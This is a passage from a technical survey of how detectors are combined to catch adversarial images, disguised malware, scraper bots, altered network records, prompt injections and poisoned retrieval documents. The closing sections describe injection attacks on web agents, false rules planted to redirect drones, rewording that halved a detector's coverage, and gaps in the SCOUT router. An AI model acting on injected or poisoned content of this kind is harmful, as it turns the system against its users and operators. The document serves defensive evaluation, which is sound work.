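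The 28.9% is a share of all the defence-aware attacks, only 46.8% of which fooled the classifier. Of the attacks that fooled it, the detectors missed 62% (28.9/46.8) and caught 38%. The two single detectors guarded classifiers that nearly every attack fooled, and they caught about 2%. The combination still did far better than the single detectors, but much of its low undetected rate is due to a classifier that was harder to fool.

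An attack that must also evade the detectors can find it harder to fool the classifier. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ordinary PGD fooled the classifier 96% of the time and the defence-aware version 69%. On CIFAR-10 the drop was small, from 49.3% to 46.8%.

Some of the undetected attacks may not have been true attacks, because a classifier that labels an altered 0 as an 8 is right if everybody now sees an 8. In a study with human volunteers on SVHN, all five people who labelled an image chose the attacker's target digit for about 70% of the undetected attacks built without access to the classifier's parameters. This doesn't explain the 28.9%, however, because the altered CIFAR-10 images did not reliably look like the target class.

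This attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, which permits a total distortion of about 1.7. That is nearly ten times the 0.18 that beat the three weak detectors in 2017, so by this comparison the 2020 defence was much stronger. However, its inventors designed the defence-aware attack themselves, and a better attack could only raise the undetected rate.

### Learning how to combine the scores

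The problem may be the one-flag rule, which discards most of what the detectors measure. A detector that barely clears an image counts the same as one that clears it with complete confidence. Two later studies fed the detectors' raw scores into a model that learns to combine them.

In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) built ENAD, which combines three detectors that examine a classifier's hidden layers. Logistic regression, a statistical method that learns a weight for each detector's score, turns the scores into one probability that the image is adversarial. Their tests covered two networks, three datasets and four attacks. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random benign one. Random guessing would score 50%.

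ENAD matched or beat all three single detectors in 22 of the 24 settings, though the gains were mostly modest. With one network on CIFAR-10, the best single detector had an AUROC of 85.2% for DeepFool, and ENAD had 89.4%. The single detectors were already close to 100% for FGSM, so there was almost no room for improvement.

In these tests, the regression learned its weights from the same type of attack it was tested on. Craighero and colleagues also trained it on FGSM alone and tested it on the other three attacks. ENAD then had the best AUROC in only 7 of 18 settings, and one of its own components beat it in all six settings on SVHN. The worst case was BIM on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, where ENAD scored 60% on one network while one of its components scored 98%. Another component scored 31%, which means it usually rated attacks as less suspicious than benign images.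 That component had done very well on FGSM, so the regression had probably given it a large weight.

*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines nine simple tests. Each test alters the image, for instance by rotating it or adding noise, and scores how much the classifier's prediction changes. None is reliable on its own. For example, reducing the number of colours caught 98% of Carlini–Wagner attacks but only 6% of BIM attacks. A small neural network called AdvJudge uses all nine scores to decide whether the image is adversarial.

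AdvJudge caught 94% of attacks on ImageNet photographs, and 92% of the images it flagged were attacks. Its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single test. Half the test images were attacks, so it must have wrongly flagged about 8% of benign images. At that rate, if 1% of inputs were attacks, only about one in ten flagged images would be an attack.

A learned combination can also treat a detector's high score as evidence that an altered image is benign. Liu and colleagues examined a Carlini–Wagner image that AdvJudge had cleared. Its noise score was 2.9, typical of such attacks and far above the benign average of 0.4. According to a tool that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's decision, this high score pushed the verdict strongly towards "benign". A neural network can make this error unless its designer rules it out, whereas a rule that counts flags cannot,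 because a higher score from one detector never reduces the count.

Neither study tested its detectors against an adaptive attacker. Craighero and colleagues expect the variety of detectors to make ENAD hard to fool, but leave testing this to future work. The AdvJudge study used only fixed attacks aimed at the classifier.

Learning the combination may not solve the problem. The learned weights reflect how attacks scored in training, and an adaptive attacker can produce images that score differently. The one-flag rule requires the attacker to evade every detector, whereas a weighted sum can let a low score from one detector cancel a high score from another. If an attacker can make every score look like that of a benign image, no way of combining the scores will help.

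### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

So far the case against strong combinations rests on particular attacks on particular defences, and a new combination might withstand them all. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) makes a more general argument by proving that anyone with a robust detector can, in principle, build a robust classifier from it.

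Here "detector" means the whole system, which either labels the input or rejects it. A detector is robust on a genuine image $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Rejecting the genuine image counts as a failure, so a detector can't do well by rejecting everything.

Now suppose somebody alters $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier receives the altered image $\hat{x}$ and has to label it without rejecting it:

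1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

If the detector is robust on $x$, the search always succeeds, because $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find another image $x'$ instead, but $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$. Within that distance the detector gives only correct labels, so the label for $x'$ is still correct. The classifier is therefore robust to changes of up to $\epsilon/2$ on every image where the detector is robust to changes of up to $\epsilon$.

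The factor of two also appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The paper also proves a converse, that a classifier robust to $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust to $\epsilon$, although this detector may reject more genuine images.

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measures of pixel change obey it, but the size of an adversarial patch doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover patch attacks.

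The bigger caveat is that nobody could run this classifier, because searching every image within $\epsilon/2$ is intractable for a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out strong detectors. It shows only that a strong detector implies a strong but impractically slow classifier. The paper argues that even this would be surprising, because the construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that too little data, rather than too little computation, limits robust classifiers. Finding a way to gain robustness from computation alone would undercut the argument.

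This gives a way to check published claims. Adding up a system's false-rejection rate, missed-attack rate and ordinary error rate gives an upper limit on how often it fails. The paper did this for 14 detectors and compared each result with the best robust classifiers of the time at half the distance. In 12 cases, the claim implied a far better classifier than anyone had built. One of the 12 was the statistical test from the weak combination of 2017. Its published rates implied at least 43% robust accuracy for distortions up to 2.7, but an attack had beaten it and two other detectors together with an average distortion of 0.18.

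The theorem also applies to combinations, however many detectors they contain and whatever rule joins them. On CIFAR-10, the observer networks missed 14.6% of PGD attacks and rejected almost no clean images, and the classifier was wrong on 7% of clean images. If these figures held against every attack of that size, the system would be robust on at least 78% of images. Assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the permitted change was 51 steps out of 255, so the theorem would give a classifier with 78% accuracy under changes of about 25 steps. The best classifier in the paper's comparison had 44% accuracy under changes of 13 steps. This calculation suggests that the observer networks' figures would not hold against an attacker who knew the defence, and Sivamani and colleagues never claimed that they would.

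The three-detector combination from 2020 passes the same check. Its false rejections (5%), undetected attacks (28.9%) and ordinary errors (7.4%) leave at least 58.7% robust accuracy for changes of 8 steps, while the best classifier reached 79% at 4 steps. (These comparison figures are from 2021 or earlier, so a new claim needs newer ones.)

A detector can fail even when its claims look plausible. The statistical test that let through 97.8% of defence-aware attacks in the 2020 comparison was one of two detectors out of 14 whose claims had looked plausible, with an implied robust accuracy of 66%.

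## Malware scanners and network intrusion detectors

Unlike an image, which survives small changes to any of its pixels, a program may stop working if an attacker changes the wrong byte. Attackers therefore disguise malware with changes that preserve its behaviour, such as appending unused bytes to the file or swapping an instruction for an equivalent one. Malware disguised to fool one scanner often fails to fool another, so combinations look more promising here than they did for images. The studies below date from 2009 to 2024, and their figures describe the scanners and attacks of those years. Most of the detectors look for malware or bots rather than tampering, but the combining rules work the same way.

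### A random chain of antivirus scanners

*Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (Crawford, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proposed keeping a large collection of scanners and picking a few at random for each batch of files. The chosen scanners form a screening chain under the one-flag rule, checking each file in turn until one flags it. Because the choice is random, attackers can't practise on the exact set of scanners that will check their file.

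Suppose 30 scanners in a collection of 67 would flag a certain disguised file, and the system picks five. The chance that all five miss it is

$$\frac{37}{67}\times\frac{36}{66}\times\frac{35}{65}\times\frac{34}{64}\times\frac{33}{63}\approx 0.045,$$

so the chain catches the file about 95% of the time, and runs about two scanners on average before it stops. The scanners don't have to be independent for this to hold. The system draws them at random, and the count of 30 already reflects any weaknesses they share.

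Crawford and colleagues altered malware until it got past one of two machine-learning detectors, then submitted 200 of the altered files to VirusTotal, a website that ran each file through 67 scanners. They didn't build a chain of scanners, but used the share of scanners that flagged each file to calculate that a chain of five scanners would catch 95% of the files and a chain of ten would catch 99.5%.

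They name false positives and slow scanning as weaknesses but do not measure either. If each scanner wrongly flagged 1% of benign files, independently of the others, a chain of five would reject 4.9% of benign files and a chain of ten 9.6%. A screening chain also saves no time on the files it accepts, because each must pass every scanner.

The coverage figures are probably optimistic too. The attack targeted two detectors outside the 67, and Crawford and colleagues warn that an attack designed to fool many scanners at once could do much better. Random selection also gives attackers repeated chances. The file in the example has a 4.5% chance of getting past one chain, but about a 60% chance of getting past at least one of 20 separately drawn chains.

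### How much a second scanner adds

Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, tested pairs of scanners on malware not altered for the experiment. They collected 1,599 malicious programs in 2008 with honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks) and submitted them repeatedly to the signature-matching parts of 32 antivirus products. Under the one-flag rule, 163 of the 496 possible pairs missed less than the best single product, and 91 missed nothing.

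How many submissions a pair missed depended on which products it combined. Fourteen of the 15 pairs made from the six weakest products still missed at least 10% of submissions, while 11 of the 84 pairs that combined one of those six with one of the 14 strongest missed none.

A second product can also catch malware that the first stops detecting. One product stopped detecting 586 of the programs it had detected earlier, perhaps because its vendor had withdrawn signatures that caused false alarms. But all the test files were malware, so the study didn't measure how many benign files a pair would reject. The files were also less varied than their number suggests, since 1,054 of them belonged to just 81 families.

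In *Waste not*, Marques, Rhode and Gashi (2021) tested 37 neural networks that monitor a program's processor, memory and network use for up to 20 seconds. The test set had 1,925 malicious and 2,141 benign programs. A single network caught 55% of the malware on average and wrongly flagged 18% of the benign programs. Groups of ten caught 83% of the malware on average under the one-flag rule. Under the all-flags rule, groups of ten wrongly flagged 4% of the benign programs.

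Ten independent networks of average quality would have caught over 99.9% of malware under the one-flag rule, and under the all-flags rule they would have wrongly flagged fewer than one benign program in ten million. All 37 networks learned from the same ten measurements and differed mainly in their settings, so it isn't surprising that they shared many errors. In simulations from *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024), the best number of scanners to run was three to seven.

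### Three scanners and files altered to fool them

Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, combined three scanners that work in very different ways:

- MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes.
- EMBER-RF is a random forest that uses summary features, such as how often each byte value occurs.
- ssdeep divides a file into chunks, computes a short code for each, and compares the codes with those of known files.

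They altered files to fool one scanner at a time, using a tool that preserves what the program does. The tool could process 606 malicious and 101 benign files for all three targets. Each cell gives the percentage of malicious files flagged, then the percentage of benign files flagged:

| Files | At least one flag | At least two flags | All three flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 / 39.6 | 94.4 / 1.0 | 54.1 / 0 |
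| Altered to fool MalConv | 98.7 / 95.0 | 76.4 / 63.4 | 23.8 / 6.9 |
| Altered to fool EMBER-RF | 99.8 / 96.0 | 94.7 / 20.8 | 53.3 / 2.0 |
| Altered to fool ssdeep | 99.5 / 46.5 | 54.3 / 42.6 | 48.2 / 1.0 |

The one-flag rule, which Salman and colleagues call the minority rule, rejects between 46% and 96% of benign files that were altered to make the target scanner flag them. These rates would matter if somebody wanted to get a rival's legitimate software blocked. For an operator who receives disguised malware alongside ordinary benign files, the relevant figures are the coverage of altered malware (lower rows) and the false-positive rate on unaltered benign files (first row). By those figures, against malware altered to fool MalConv, the one-flag rule catches 98.7% and rejects 39.6% of benign files, while the two-flag rule catches 76.4% and rejects 1%.

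Even the 39.6% may overstate the rate for ordinary software, because EMBER-RF alone wrongly flagged 36.6% of these 101 benign files but only 11.6% of the 1,564 they came from.

The last row of the table can't be right. In the single-scanner results, ssdeep flagged all 101 benign files altered to fool it, so the one-flag rule must have flagged 100% of them. ssdeep flagged only 10.4% of the malicious ones, so the three-flag rule can't have caught 48.2%. The other three rows agree with the single-scanner results.

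The ssdeep database contained every original test file, so ssdeep recognised all the original malware. It wouldn't recognise new malware that resembled nothing in the database. In the first row, ssdeep flagged every malicious file, so 94.4% is the share that at least one of the other two scanners flagged, and 54.1% is the share that both flagged. On new malware of similar difficulty, the one-flag rule would therefore catch about 94% and the two-flag rule only about 54%.

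MalConv and EMBER-RF complemented each other well. They caught 75.7% and 72.8% of the original malware, respectively. If their detections were independent, at least one would flag 93.4% of it, and the actual figure was slightly higher. This is much better than the result for the 37 similar networks, and it supports the view of Salman and colleagues that scanners should examine different features.

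They recommend a majority vote, and argue that an attacker would have to alter a file so heavily to beat two scanners that the alteration would be easy to spot. To test whether alterations are easy to spot, they trained a model to tell altered files from originals. It recognised 99.8% of the files altered to fool MalConv and wrongly flagged 0.5% of unaltered ones. With the subtler changes used to fool ssdeep, it recognised 71% of altered files and wrongly flagged 30% of unaltered ones. The model had trained on output from the same tool, and the researchers left an attack on two scanners at once to future work.

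### Two bot detectors on real web traffic

*Detecting Malicious Web Scraping Activity* (Marques, Dabbabi and colleagues, 2018) uses five days of labelled traffic from a travel company's website. The traffic contained 4,825,011 requests from malicious scrapers (bots that copy prices and other content) and 203,418 other requests. Two tools examined every request. CommTool, a pseudonym for a commercial product, mostly runs tests in the visitor's browser, while the company's own tool, Arcane, looks for suspicious sessions in the server's logs.

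| | Scraping requests flagged | Other requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Arcane | 58.0% | 21.5% |
| CommTool | 31.4% | 0.31% |
| One-flag rule | 61.1% | 21.6% |
| All-flags rule | 28.4% | 0.17% |

If the tools were independent, the one-flag rule would have caught 71% of scraping requests. The benefit of adding a second tool depends on which one the operator already has. Adding CommTool to Arcane catches 146,998 more scraping requests and causes 270 more false alarms. Adding Arcane to CommTool catches 1,430,200 more scraping requests but causes 43,356 more false alarms.

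A flag from Arcane alone is very weak evidence of scraping. It occurs on 29.6% of scraping requests and 21.3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.4, compared with 23 for a flag from CommTool alone. This is easy to miss because 96% of all requests came from scrapers. Even among the requests that neither tool flagged, 92% were scraping.

Marques and colleagues found a better rule based on the user agent, the text a browser sends to identify itself. Arcane's flags caught additional scraping requests only for four user agents. Scrapers had used each of these from more than 1,000 internet addresses. When the researchers ignored Arcane's flags for all other user agents, the one-flag rule's false-positive rate fell from 21.6% to 0.4%, while its coverage stayed at 61.1%. They chose the four user agents using the same five days of data, so the improvement may be smaller on new traffic. Requests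 from one botnet also tend to look alike, so the five million requests amount to far fewer independent tests.

CommTool blocks the requests it flags, but Arcane still receives them in the logs afterwards, so the arrangement is formally parallel. Starvation can still occur, because Arcane becomes more reliable as a session gets longer and CommTool sometimes ends a session at the start by presenting a CAPTCHA that the bot fails. CommTool was the only tool to flag 34,896 requests that received the CAPTCHA response code. Arcane received those requests too, but not the longer sessions that might have followed.

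### Adversarial detectors for an intrusion detection system

With Arcane and CommTool, the two detectors examined different evidence, but the arrival of a request was visible to both. *TAD* (Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues, 2022) tests detectors that look for network records that an attacker has altered to get past an intrusion detection system, a classifier that separates malicious traffic from normal traffic. In one of the designs it tests, by contrast, an attack may leave no trace in the data that most of the detectors examine.

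They call their two designs "serial" and "parallel", but this describes the intrusion detection system. In both designs, every adversarial detector examines every record:

- The serial system is a single neural network with three hidden layers. The first adversarial detector starts with a copy of the first layer, the second with copies of the first two, and the third with copies of all three. All of them therefore work from the full set of features.
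- The parallel system divides the features into groups and has a separate network for each, with another network to combine their outputs. Each group also has its own adversarial detector, which sees only that group's features.

Debicha and colleagues compared three ways of combining the detectors: a majority vote; the "simple Bayes average", which takes the mean of the detectors' scores; and the Dempster–Shafer rule, which lets a detector assign part of its belief to "undecided".

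Suppose one detector assigns 0.9 to "altered" and 0.1 to "clean", while a second assigns 0.3 to "clean" and 0.7 to "undecided". The rule multiplies each pair of beliefs and gives the product to whatever conclusion is compatible with both:

| | Second: clean (0.3) | Second: undecided (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First: altered (0.9) | contradiction, 0.27 | altered, 0.63 |
| First: clean (0.1) | clean, 0.03 | clean, 0.07 |

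It then discards the contradiction and rescales the remaining 0.73 to add up to 1. This gives $0.63/0.73 = 0.86$ for "altered" and 0.14 for "clean". The second detector's disagreement has barely reduced the first one's confidence.

If no detector uses "undecided", the rule multiplies the detectors' odds. A detector with a score of 0.5 then has no effect, because its odds are 1 to 1. But a detector that gives a record a 100% probability of being clean overrides all the others.

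A majority vote does badly when an attack alters features that only one detector checks. Suppose one of nine detectors gives a record a score of 0.99 for "altered" and the other eight each give 0.45. The majority vote accepts the record by eight to one. The average is 0.51, just enough to reject it, while multiplying the odds, as Dempster–Shafer does here, gives a 95% probability of alteration. If the eight gave 0.3 instead, all three rules would accept the record. Dempster–Shafer therefore helps only if the scores from the detectors that find no alteration stay fairly close to 0.5.

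The next table gives detection rates for the parallel design, with detectors trained on all four attacks. NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017 are public network traffic datasets. A detector that flags nothing scores 50%, so the rates behave like accuracy on a test set that is half altered and half clean.

| Attack | CIC-IDS2017: majority | CIC-IDS2017: average | CIC-IDS2017: Dempster–Shafer | NSL-KDD: majority | NSL-KDD: Dempster–Shafer |
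|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| PGD | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 86.7 | 99.8 |
| DeepFool | 68.8 | 83.5 | 91.7 | 87.3 | 99.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 77.7 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 55.1 | 88.9 |

The gap between the majority vote and Dempster–Shafer is largest for the Carlini–Wagner attack on NSL-KDD. Assuming no false alarms, the majority vote's 55.1% means it caught only about 10% of altered records, while Dempster–Shafer caught 78%. Three of the nine detectors scored exactly 50% on this attack, so a majority of five needed flags from five of the other six. Debicha and colleagues believe that such detectors rarely received an altered feature, though they didn't check which features the attacks had changed. The best single detector scored 86.3%, so most of Dempster–Shafer's advantage came from preventing the ineffective detectors from outvoting the effective ones. The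 comparison omits the one-flag rule, which would also have prevented this, and doesn't report false-positive rates separately.

In the serial design, combining the detectors made little difference. On CIC-IDS2017, the first detector averaged 83.5% across the tests, and the Dempster–Shafer combination averaged 83.4%. Debicha and colleagues suggest that the three detectors classified most records the same way.

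The combined detectors also did poorly on some unfamiliar attacks. When the parallel design's detectors had trained only on FGSM, Dempster–Shafer scored 51% on Carlini–Wagner attacks in both datasets, barely better than flagging nothing. The attacker knew the intrusion detection system but not the adversarial detectors, so these attacks were not adaptive. They changed the numbers that describe the traffic by at most 10%, without producing real traffic to match.

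## Filters for language-model systems: injected prompts and poisoned documents

An attacker has much more room to reword text aimed at a language model than to disguise malware, because the text only has to keep its meaning, while the malware has to keep working.

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, a product review or a web page. For example, a forum post might tell an AI agent that it must open a link and downvote another post before it can comment. Retrieval poisoning targets systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. The attacker adds false documents that mimic relevant content (*RAGuard*, 2026). A false claim or rule in one of these documents can be enough to change the answer, even if the document contains no instructions.

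### Five text detectors for web agents

*WAInjectBench* tests five detectors that read pieces of text from web pages:

- KAD (known-answer detection) asks a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text, so KAD flags the text.
- DataSentinel does the same with a model that its developers trained against a simulated attacker.
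- PromptArmor asks GPT-4o whether the text contains a malicious instruction.
- PromptGuard is a small classifier that Meta trained on attacks and benign text.
- Embedding-T turns the text into a list of numbers and passes them to a simple classifier.

The test set has 991 malicious texts from five published attacks and 2,707 benign texts. Both groups contain comments, emails and messages, image captions, and other web text. None of the detectors was trained on attacks against web agents.

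Emails and messages show the difference between the combining rules most clearly. The benchmark publishes rates, from which these counts follow:

| | Malicious emails and messages flagged (of 31) | Benign ones flagged (of 173) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 17 (55%) | 0 |
| DataSentinel | 12 (39%) | 6 (3.5%) |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 0 |
| One-flag rule | 22 (71%) | 6 (3.5%) |
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 |

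PromptArmor and DataSentinel must have caught 17 + 12 − 22 = 7 of the same attacks. If they were independent, they would share 6.6 on average, so the one-flag rule gained about as much as it would from independent detectors. The majority vote needs three flags, but only these two detectors flagged any of the attacks, so it caught none. A two-flag rule would have caught the seven shared attacks.

All six false rejections came from DataSentinel, so adding it to PromptArmor under the one-flag rule rejects six more benign messages, while catching five more attacks. If 1% of messages were malicious, less than 5% of the messages flagged only by DataSentinel would be attacks, though this estimate is rough because the counts are small.

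The result was very different for image captions that contain instructions. PromptArmor caught 38 of 94, PromptGuard 12 and DataSentinel 9. The one-flag rule also caught only 38, because the two weaker detectors caught nothing that PromptArmor had missed. Three independent detectors with the same rates would have caught about 50.

Combining detectors may add little when one of them already catches nearly everything. In one set of malicious web text, PromptArmor caught 109 of 114 pieces and DataSentinel caught three of the remaining five. *WAInjectBench* attributes the small gain to overlap between the detectors, but PromptArmor had left only five pieces to catch.

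### The five detectors over the whole text set

The totals also reveal how a two-flag rule would have performed, which the benchmark doesn't report:

| | Attacks caught (of 991) | Benign texts rejected (of 2,707) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor alone | 274 (27.7%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| One-flag rule | 305 (30.8%) | 46 (1.7%) |
| Two flags (calculated) | 183 (18.5%) | 0 |
| Majority vote (three flags) | 58 (5.9%) | 0 |

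The five detectors raised 46 false alarms in total, and the one-flag rule rejected 46 benign texts, so no benign text set off more than one detector. This favours rules that require agreement, because a rule requiring two flags would have rejected none of the benign texts.

The majority vote did so badly because KAD and Embedding-T never flagged an attack, which meant that all three of the other detectors had to flag it to reach a majority. Ineffective detectors also outvoted effective ones in the intrusion-detection tests by Debicha and colleagues.

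Compared with PromptArmor alone, the one-flag rule catches 31 more attacks and rejects 43 more benign texts. If 100 of 10,000 texts were attacks, it would catch about three more attacks and wrongly reject 157 more benign texts. All five detectors missed 686 attacks in the test set. Most of these either contained no explicit instruction, like a caption that gives a false price, or surrounded the instruction with other text.

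Using different evidence can help more than adding another text detector. The five text detectors together caught 1.4% of the malicious pop-ups, while GPT-4o caught 75% from screenshots of the same kind of attack. Adding four more image detectors under the one-flag rule raised the catch rate to 85%, but false alarms on benign screenshots rose from 0.3% to 16.8%. Most of the extra false alarms came from a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, a small open image-and-text model, which flagged 12% of benign screenshots on its own.

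These rates apply to single pieces of text or single images, and a web page usually contains several. The benign comments came from 120 pages with an average of 6.7 pieces each. The one-flag rule rejected 2.5% of the pieces. If false alarms were independent, it would reject about 15.5% of the pages.

The benchmark includes one small test of an attacker who adapts. The researchers reworded malicious forum posts by hand to remove explicit instructions, and PromptArmor's coverage fell from 70% to 36%. (The main results give 61% for the original posts, a difference that the benchmark doesn't explain.)

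### Why the best detector changes with the input

Newer detectors do better on some inputs, but Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that success on one benchmark says little about another. Liu tested fifteen detectors on the outputs of tools that AI agents use, such as calendars and bank records, and on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code. With thresholds set to flag 1% of benign inputs, the results for two of the detectors were:

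| | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

AgentDojo and τ-bench are the two agent benchmarks. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and Horizon-Labs on inputs that resemble tool outputs. All the attacks were fixed, so Liu treats the measured rates as upper bounds on the rates against an adaptive attacker.

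The two detectors look complementary, but combining them under the one-flag rule would block many tasks through false alarms. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's benign tool outputs, including a message confirming a password change. A task usually involves several tool outputs, and one false alarm can stop it, so PIGuard would have blocked 60% of the tasks. An operator would do better to use PIGuard for emails and Horizon-Labs for tool outputs, provided the system could reliably choose the right detector for each input.

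### How SCOUT chooses detectors

*Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a system that makes this choice separately for each input. SCOUT has seven fast detectors, ranging from a keyword scanner to a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier, that take at most about 0.06 seconds per input. It also has a judge, GPT-4o, that takes about 1.5 seconds.

Before SCOUT goes into use, the operator runs every detector on 400 labelled reference inputs, called anchors, and records each verdict and how long it took. SCOUT then handles a new input as follows:

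1. It retrieves the ten anchors that most resemble the input in structure, such as the type of attack and where the attacker hid it. The search tries to ignore the topic.
2. A small language model, the predictor, reads a description of each detector and that detector's records on the five nearest anchors. It predicts whether the detector will be right about the new input and how long it will take.
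3. SCOUT runs the fast detectors that the predictor expects to be right. If there are none, it calls the judge.
4. The chosen detectors vote. Each detector's weight is 0.6 times its accuracy on the ten retrieved anchors plus 0.4 times its accuracy on all 400.
5. If at least 87.5% of the total weight is on one side, that verdict stands. Otherwise SCOUT calls the judge, unless the predictor expects the judge to be wrong, in which case the side with more weight wins.

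A detector that was right on nine of the ten retrieved anchors and 70% of all anchors has a weight of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. If it and a detector with weight 0.75 flag an input but a third with weight 0.40 does not, the flags have 1.57 of the total weight of 1.97, or 80%. That is too little to settle the case, so the input goes to the judge. With equal weights, even six detectors out of seven have only 85.7% of the total, which is also too little. The fast detectors therefore usually have to all agree to settle a case, unless the one that disagrees has a low weight.

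### SCOUT against fixed combinations

Zhang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 255 attacks and 195 benign inputs. In the table, a cascade lets the fast detectors vote and calls the judge when the vote is too close:

| Method | Attacks caught | Benign inputs rejected | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no judge | 74.9% | 28.2% | 26 |
| Judge on every input | 88.2% | 2.1% | 656 |
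| Cascade without the predictor | 91.0% | 6.7% | 463 |
| Cascade with equal weights | 92.2% | 6.7% | 516 |
| SCOUT | 93.7% | 7.2% | 395 |

The comparison omits the one-flag rule, which would have rejected at least 70% of benign inputs because one of the seven detectors alone rejects that many.

SCOUT's clearest advantage over the cascades is speed. It caught only four more attacks than the equal-weight cascade and rejected one more benign input. Zhang and colleagues also chose the 87.5% threshold using the same test set. Compared with the judge alone, SCOUT caught about 14 more attacks and rejected about ten more benign inputs. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, about 12% of SCOUT's rejections would be correct, compared with 30% of the judge's.

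Zhang and colleagues trained a single small language model to label inputs as attacks or benign. On this test set, it was 97.3% accurate, against 93.3% for SCOUT. On three outside benchmarks, however, it caught only 25% to 47% of attacks, while SCOUT, with GPT-4o as its judge, caught 86% to 97%. This fits Liu's finding that detectors work best on inputs like those they were trained on, and it is better evidence for routing than SCOUT's small lead over the cascades.

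### When SCOUT leaves out the right detector

The predictor is right about a fast detector 74% of the time. When it wrongly predicts that a detector will fail, SCOUT leaves that detector out, and the attack may never reach a detector that could have caught it.

Suppose the predictor excludes DeBERTa, the only fast detector that would flag a certain attack. The remaining detectors all clear the input, so SCOUT accepts it without calling the judge. If DeBERTa had run, its flag would probably have made the vote close enough to trigger the judge. A single routing error can therefore keep the attack from both DeBERTa and the judge, either of which might have stopped it.

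IHEval, one of the outside benchmarks, tests conflicts between instructions from different sources, and most of the fast detectors do poorly on it. GPT-4o alone missed 4 of the 500 attacks, while SCOUT missed 69. At least 65 attacks that GPT-4o would have caught must have got through because SCOUT never called it.

SCOUT wrongly rejected 87 of the 500 benign inputs, while the judge rejected 187, and SCOUT took about a third as long as the judge. If 1% of inputs were attacks, then for every 10,000 inputs, skipping the judge would let through 13 more attacks and avoid 1,980 false rejections. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage one attack can do.

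On the main test set, SCOUT missed 16 attacks, but it had sent 14 of them to the judge, which cleared them. For each of those 14, SCOUT had either selected none of the fast detectors or selected detectors that disagreed, in which case at least one had flagged the attack. One of the 14 was an attempt to misuse an agent's tools. DeBERTa catches all 42 attacks of that type when it runs alone, so either SCOUT had left it out or the judge overruled its flag. Letting DeBERTa reject inputs by itself would have stopped this attack, but DeBERTa also rejects 33% of benign inputs.

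Adding detectors to SCOUT can lower its coverage, which cannot happen under the one-flag rule. When two were added, coverage fell from 93.7% to 89.8% and false rejections fell from 7.2% to 5.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also passed the missed attacks to an agent with simulated tools, and the agent carried out all 16. They didn't test attackers who target the router, for example by making an attack resemble anchors on which the wrong detectors did well.

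### Replacing a rejected document

A system's false-rejection rate can depend on what counts as a rejection. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter for systems that connect language models to outside tools. The filter can deny a request or refer it onwards. Its false-rejection rate is 11.7% if both count as rejections, but 1.5% if only denials do.

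The defence in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* moves on to the next document in the ranking instead. The researchers tested it on a simulated system in which a language model directs drones and ground vehicles that guard gates. For each command, the system looks up the most relevant of 60 written rules in three categories (workflow, rules of engagement, and capability).

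The attacker adds false rules that send every unit to one gate. Each rule contains words that are common in all kinds of commands, so it ranks highly in almost any search. A single false rule reached the top three for 17 of the 20 commands tested. With five, an average of 2.65 of the top three rules were false.

The defence combines two detectors under the one-flag rule:

- A one-class SVM learns a boundary around the genuine rules and flags anything outside it.
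- The category-spread detector finds the distance to the nearest rule in each category, then subtracts the smallest distance from the largest. A genuine rule should be close to its own category and far from at least one other. Distances of 0.05, 0.28 and 0.30 give a spread of 0.25, and the detector clears the rule. Distances of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.27 give 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.17, so it flags the rule.

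The pair caught all 24 false rules and rejected none of the 60 genuine ones. No false rule reached the language model at any poisoning level tested, from one false rule (1.6% of the database) to 20 (25%). The checks added about 7 milliseconds per command.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the test used the same 60 genuine rules the detectors had learned from. In the published formula for category spread, each of these rules is therefore its own nearest rule, at a distance of zero, an advantage that a new genuine rule would not have.

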